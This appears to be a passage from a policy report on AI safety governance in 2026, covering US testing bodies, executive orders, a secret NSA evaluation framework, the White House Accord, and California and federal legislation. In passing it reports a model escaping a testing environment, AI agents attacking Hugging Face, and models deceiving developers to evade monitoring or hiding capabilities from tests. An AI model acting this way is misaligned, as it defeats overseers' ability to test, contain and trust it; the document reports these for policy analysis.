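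Supporters of a law disagree about what it should do. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill would be much broader than the one Labour promised, which concerned only the few companies at the frontier, and would take longer to write and meet more opposition. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wants a new international treaty on superintelligence. ControlAI and LabourList would make AISI itself the regulator. That would give its findings legal force but could end the informal cooperation that produces them. A separate regulator that acted on AISI's findings would probably reduce that risk.

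Because early access is no longer certain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want AISI to help build a British industry of private firms that test AI, and to research problems such as tracing what AI agents have done. Both would be useful if Washington cut off access again, but private testers, like AISI, need a developer's permission.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI has had a far worse year than AISI. Its director was dismissed in April 2026, within days of being hired, and the successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has also served as its acting director, the Associated Press reports. There might have been a good reason for the dismissal, but an administration that thought the work important would probably have found a permanent replacement by November.

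The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI models perform. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained about this in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August. He quoted a finding from a July evaluation by CAISI and AISI that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to Khanna, the model escaped from a testing environment in August. The centre was evidently still evaluating models, and at least some of its joint findings with AISI reached Congress.

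More recently, officials asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics see a loss of independence and fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, to be decided in secret at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

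Others think that the move could help the centre. An office that the president's advisers listen to may get more money, and its warnings could reach someone who can act on them. CAISI had little power where it was. Even OpenAI, whose models it tests, had asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

A testing body can work close to political leaders and still be trustworthy. AISI is part of a ministry, and its directors wrote their warning to the prime minister personally. But the public could read that letter the next day, and anyone can compare AISI's published results with what ministers claim. The public can't make that comparison for CAISI, because it has stopped publishing. It stopped before the Associated Press reported the new arrangement in November, so the arrangement may not be the cause.

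A larger budget, a permanent director and a return to publishing would support the optimistic reading, but none of these had happened by November. The administration's main testing effort is the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Officials may learn a good deal from those tests, but the public will not be able to check their findings.

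## The White House: from the 2023 executive order to the Super Intelligence Force

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of frontier models to report the results of their own tests to the American government, which later asked to test such models itself in secret. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot give them new powers over private companies, so any duty it places on a company must rest on a law Congress has already passed. The next president can also revoke it with a signature.

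### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden's order covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That was several times the usual estimates for GPT-4, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because even a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

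A company above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training and share the results of its red-team tests. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters to the department as well.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. Critics objected that Congress had written the law to deal with wartime shortages, not to supervise software companies. The Commerce Department answered that it had to know whether American industry could supply safe and reliable AI for defence. The department began asking companies for information in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the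 rule when Biden left office.

The order gave officials no power to stop a model's release. If a company's red team had found that a model could explain how to make a nerve agent, the company would have had to report this but could still have released the model.

### What Trump revoked, and what he kept

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reporting duty ended, and the quarterly rule never took effect. The government's AI Safety Institute survived. Its agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also survived, because the companies had made them voluntarily.

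The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Three days after revoking it, Trump signed another order that described existing AI policies as barriers to American leadership and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. These reasons fit the parts of Biden's order about discrimination and workers' rights better than the reporting duty, which applied to a handful of very large companies and mostly covered results they already had. Trump did not explain why the government no longer needed to see those results. Judging by that decision alone, his administration did not revoke the order because it had weighed the severe risks and found them small.

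It did address them six months later, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan was mostly about building data centres, exporting American technology and removing regulation, but it also accepted that the most powerful models might create new dangers in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that developers do not fully understand how their models work. It assigned the renamed testing centre, CAISI, to examine frontier models for such dangers, and called for more research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. It kept one of Biden's biosecurity measures in a stricter form by recommending that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

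The administration recognised most of the dangers that had worried its predecessor, but its plan did not bring back the reporting duty. The administration relied instead on developers to volunteer the information.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It begins by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the rest concerns defence. For example, it gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies could share newly found software flaws and coordinate the fixes. The clearinghouse would have been useful for the PHP flaws in October, but it is unclear how much of it was working by then.

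Section 3 of the order deals with frontier models. It gave three bodies until 1 August to design a system for testing them: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The system works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
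2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure who need time to repair their systems.
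4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The period can last at most thirty days, so a company could offer three. It ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so an official who wanted to block a model could still look for authority there.

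Trump's order is weaker than Biden's in that its tests are voluntary and measure only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's reports were compulsory and included biological risks. A model that could help make a virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Trump's order is stronger in that officials can examine the model themselves, whereas Biden's officials were to receive a company's account of its own tests. This is an improvement if developers take part and the agencies have enough skilled people.

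The Congressional Research Service warns that the system will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the threshold covers too few models or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provided no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. CISA is especially weak. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and the latest White House budget proposal would cut another $700 million. The NSA will probably have to do most of the technical work.

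### Why the framework is secret

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, on time. Three days later, officials presented it to a few large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and told them the public would not see it.

Some of its contents have come out through people familiar with the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that most worry Washington. The developers of those Chinese models were unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test anyway.

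Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it. This would restrict internal use only for a few weeks at the end of development, which would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the administration did not respond when asked why it keeps the framework private. The administration has since argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be secret, according to TechRadar. This is clearly true of the benchmarks, because a list of the attacks the NSA considers most dangerous would help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do.

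Withholding the definition of a covered model or the names of participating companies is much harder to justify. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could withhold the dangerous details and publish the rest, and that full secrecy invites suspicions of favouritism whether a model passes or fails. Secrecy also weakens a voluntary system, since a company that was not at the briefing has little reason to join a scheme whose terms it does not know. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from both left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

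Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, partly defends the secrecy in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He agrees that a secret process inspires little confidence, but thinks there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. In his view, the tests mainly give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He is probably right about what the tests are for, but that also means nobody should treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe.

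Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wanted to know who was participating and what legal authority the framework had. The government released 132 pages within two weeks, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

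The framework's results might stay secret even if the framework itself became public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says that the rules reported so far don't require the government or the companies to publish a review or disclose who took part. The same preference for secrecy may explain why CAISI went quiet. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, cites reports in June that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings.

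The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants outside checks on the NSA's work that would let the benchmarks stay classified. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. She suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models, which would take some extra time. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers.

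### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing. The same month, his administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, from the Fable and Mythos lines. The government objected to their advanced cyber capabilities and barred Anthropic from providing the models to any foreign national.

Export controls can also affect people inside the United States. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in San Francisco. An AI company has customers all over the world, usually does not know their citizenship, and employs many foreign researchers. A ban on access by foreign nationals can therefore force the company to withdraw a model from everyone until it can identify which users are foreign nationals.

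The suspension seems to have been short. According to figures that Nolan cites, Britain's AISI was already testing Mythos 5 in July, though most of its staff are foreign nationals under American law. Either the government had lifted or loosened the restriction within weeks, or it had made an exception for an ally. It is unclear what Anthropic had to do in return.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the US government never acts. The government identified a dangerous capability, and a leading developer had to withdraw a commercial product. No other Western government is known to have forced the withdrawal of a frontier model. The US government also acted fairly quickly and without waiting for Congress, which ordinary regulation would not have allowed.

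The objection is that the government acted informally and did not have to account for its decision. It published no standard that the models had failed, so other developers could not tell what would get their own models suspended. If the government relied on the 2018 export control law, Anthropic would also have had little chance of challenging the decision, because that law exempts most such decisions from the usual forms of judicial review. Two months later, a group of senators was still asking which legal authorities the administration meant to use.

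Outsiders also cannot rule out other motives for the restriction. TechRadar describes weeks of conflict between Anthropic and the government, including an attempt by Trump to blacklist the company. The restriction may have been a sensible response to a dangerous model, but a president who wanted to punish a company could have done the same thing. A published standard would have helped outsiders tell which explanation was right.

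There is a case for acting first and explaining later. If a model can find serious flaws in most of the world's software, the government may have only days to act, and a formal hearing could reveal what the model can do. But that justifies withholding the reasons for a few weeks, not for several months.

Export controls are also a poor tool for most AI safety problems. They determine who can use a model, but they do nothing about American criminals who use it or about agents that escape from a developer's own tests, as happened that summer.

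The suspension also made the framework less voluntary, because a company that declines a review now knows that the government can take its model off the market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than Biden's approach. People who want stricter regulation dislike it for nearly the same reason, since a licensing law would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal.

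### The Accord of 29 September

According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, Trump told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone in mid-September that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", but conceded that "we have to be careful". About two weeks later, he invited the heads of the AI companies to the White House to sign a safety agreement.

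Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models, so the Accord does not cover every large American developer.

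Each signatory promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

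The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. The accord goes further in some ways than the Seoul commitments of 2024. It covers training as well as release, and its promises of an outside auditor and a board committee are firmer than anything in the Seoul text. Its reference to unintended hacking responds directly to what happened at Hugging Face.

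But the Accord has no deadline, and it lacks the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below a set threshold. A signatory must "remediate" the problems it finds, but can decide for itself what counts as a problem and when it is fixed.

Each company also picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work to common accounting standards and can lose their licence.

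Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements. It could still have some legal effect, because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers and might have a case against a company that advertised its audits without carrying them out.

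The signatories also agreed that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Anyone who proposes a law with these four requirements can now point out that six companies have accepted them in principle. Nobody appears to have published an audit under the Accord yet, though two months is probably too little time for a proper one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

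The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times lists Vice President Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Treasury Secretary Bessent. The members are senior enough to get agencies to cooperate, but most have other large jobs, and few are experts on how AI models work.

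Under its reported charter, the group has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Counting from Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts instead from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February.

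At that first meeting, the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The study would be broader than Executive Order 14409, which deals only with cyber capabilities. The group discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account. Michael took on designing a system for developers to report incidents, and the next day three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

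Clayton initially sounded strict. According to MeriTalk, he said on 17 October that the public wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He used Anthropic's visa applications to explain why the group was considering compulsory reporting.

A month before its meeting on 12 November, the group had warned developers that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its tone had changed by that meeting, where members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials also urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so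 that AI companies would be more willing to report serious ones.

Leniency towards companies that report incidents is a reasonable idea. American aviation has used it for decades, and pilots who promptly report their own mistakes can often avoid a penalty. But airlines also have a legal duty to report serious accidents, so leniency there adds reports about smaller problems. Without such a duty, AI companies could gain protection for the incidents they choose to disclose and keep quiet about the rest. By mid-November, the administration had not announced any compulsory reporting. Promises of leniency from other agencies could also be awkward for Ferguson, whose agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over past incidents.

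Democrats doubt that the group will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts says it lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey has asked whether it will produce real protections or only publicity. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue with the industry, and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. His comparison partly supports the critics, since banks talk frankly to the Federal Reserve in part because it can inspect their books and fine them.

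The group's main task is a report that is not yet due, so it is too early to call the group a failure. But it began work 75 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and any rule it recommends will come later still.

### Who is responsible for what

Responsibility for AI safety in the executive branch was split among at least eight offices at the end of 2026.

| Task | Who is responsible | What they can compel |
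|---|---|---|
| Coordinating policy | Super Intelligence Force (Clayton) | Nothing directly |
| Deciding which models are "covered" | Director of the NSA | Nothing, if a developer does not take part |
| Setting up the voluntary tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Nothing |
| Following up the Accord | Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Nothing |
| Designing incident reporting | Emil Michael, Pentagon | Nothing yet |
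| Evaluating models and methods | CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), Commerce Department | Nothing |
| Restricting exports | Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Can forbid access by foreign nationals |
| Protecting consumers | FTC (Ferguson) | Documents and testimony; can sue |
| Prosecuting crimes | Justice Department | Can bring criminal charges |

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to coordinate its cases and work with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's stated concerns as protecting American technology and preventing misuse by foreign states, criminals, and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Those concerns do not clearly cover an accident in a developer's test, where nobody intended a crime.

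The offices with real legal powers mostly act after harm has occurred. The exception is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can act beforehand, but only over foreign access. The offices that study models before release cannot compel anything. Suppose the NSA found that a new model could shut down a regional power grid, and its developer still wanted to sell it to American customers. The NSA's director could classify it as a covered frontier model and warn the White House. Trump could call the company, and it would probably listen after what happened to Anthropic in June. But no official has a clear legal duty to decide whether the model is safe enough to release, or an undisputed power to stop its sale in the United States.

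## Congress and the US states

Only Congress can give a federal official clear power to hold back a dangerous model, and it has not done so. It also has not passed a law on how frontier developers must manage severe risks, so most of the binding American rules on that subject are state laws. The most important come from California.

States can pass such laws to protect their residents unless a federal law overrides them. California has more leverage than other states because so much of the industry is there. Newsom (2024), the state's governor, counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California when he vetoed an earlier safety bill. A company that has to write a safety framework for California will probably use the same one everywhere.

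### California's two bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's *SB 1047*. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this.

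Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored the setting in which a model was used and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

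Newsom's first objection is a good argument for covering more models rather than none. A year later, he also signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. He more likely changed his mind because SB 53 requires much less of developers.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law adopts key elements of a report by a California expert group, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), differs from SB 1047 on almost every important point.

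| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | Safety protocol and auditor's report, both with redactions | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
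| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Not restricted |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

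SB 53 mostly makes developers describe what they do. Its strongest clause lets the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This turns promises like those companies made at the Seoul summit into legal duties. But each company still writes its own framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which a rule that applied only to released models would exclude. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

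The two bills differ most in what counts as an incident. Under SB 1047, a developer had to report any event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, including through a model acting on its own without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack would quite possibly have qualified. If so, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within three days of discovering its agents' role. Under SB 53, a developer generally has to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but the developer has to report this only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

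Outsiders do not yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

SB 53's fines are also much smaller. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's $1 million fine also applies to missing paperwork, but it is just 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it, so it would hardly deter a developer with a valuable model to launch.

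### Laws and bills in other states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies that certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain some protection from lawsuits if its model hurt somebody. This would give companies a reason to accept outside checks, but certifiers competing for their business might be lenient.

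Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia wrote HB 286, a bill much like SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill did not pass the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI did not keep him from winning.

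### The fight over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A preemption clause can set a ceiling, which removes stricter state rules, or a floor, which removes only weaker ones. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, a ceiling would remove New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would keep it and replace only California's 15-day deadline.

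In 2025, Republicans tried to block state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. They added the moratorium to a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters such as Ted Cruz of Texas, who evidently lacked the votes to keep the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed shortly before the vote.

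Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the Associated Press, the framework called for measures on child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. The list does not include severe harm from frontier models, so Congress could follow it and still leave that risk to the companies.

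In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy and civil liberties, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law on their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures is a statute.

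Butler is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but political pressure can still stop or weaken state legislation. Utah's bill died after a letter. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, although no court had yet ruled. The original act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, though, and California's frontier AI law has survived.

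The main bill meant to settle the question is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. A draft they circulated in June would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption.

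The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte has not endorsed her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

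A floor also raises the question of who decides which law is stricter. A state might require reports within 24 hours but define an incident so narrowly that companies rarely have to report anything.

### One national rule or fifty

The industry's argument for a national rule is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

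CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, debated Fiefia and Butler on 1 December. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), he warns that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is a fair complaint about AI laws in general, but small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations, the threshold used in California's law, Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act. Because they share this threshold, frontier rules also vary less than one would expect from the number of bills.

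A better argument for a national rule is that a pandemic or a runaway AI agent would cross state borders. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state offices lack. Fiefia himself accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of subjects such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

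The main argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can try out rules that Congress might later adopt. He also says that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and that a freeze of that length could stop states from responding to new risks.

Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Such a law would be better than leaving AI regulation to the states, because it would bind developers wherever they are based. But if Congress preempted state laws and replaced them with a weak federal law, or with nothing, it would remove the few binding rules that exist.

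### What Congress has done since 2023

Congress has discussed AI often since 2023. That year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a bipartisan working group and held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators met technology executives and other guests. In 2024 the group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and build safeguards, according to the Florida broadcaster WFTV.

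In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the resulting report emphasised funding and contained little about guardrails. They also list bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data that failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to these failures, because the press and the public never learned why the bills mattered. Public hearings might have helped, but they would not have changed the minds of senators who opposed regulation.

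Congress passed a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. The law is useful but does not cover frontier developers' safety practices. Republicans, who controlled both houses in 2025 and 2026, concentrated on innovation and made no major push for safeguards. Still, several bills on severe AI risks were before Congress or in preparation by autumn 2026.

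| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat), Obernolte (Republican) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; restrict state laws |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch"; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
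| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune (Republican), Klobuchar (Democrat) | No text published by mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until rules exist |

None of these bills had become law by December. Any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, told reporters that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything", and on frontier models that perception is correct.

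### Committees, sixty votes and the veto

AI affects the work of a dozen congressional committees, and none wants to give it up. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from it and other committees "makes no sense". His objection is partly self-interested, but a new panel would also need months to hire staff who know the subject.

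The second obstacle is the filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills. The Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need four Republican votes. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them, because several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, have helped lead the push for action.

The presidential veto is much harder to overcome. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, based on the 259 House seats they held by 1 December. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies.

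A provision is harder to veto if it is attached to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI properly this way. The plan is realistic, although Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left technology companies' legal protections in place. Congress overrode him within days.

### Plans for the new Congress

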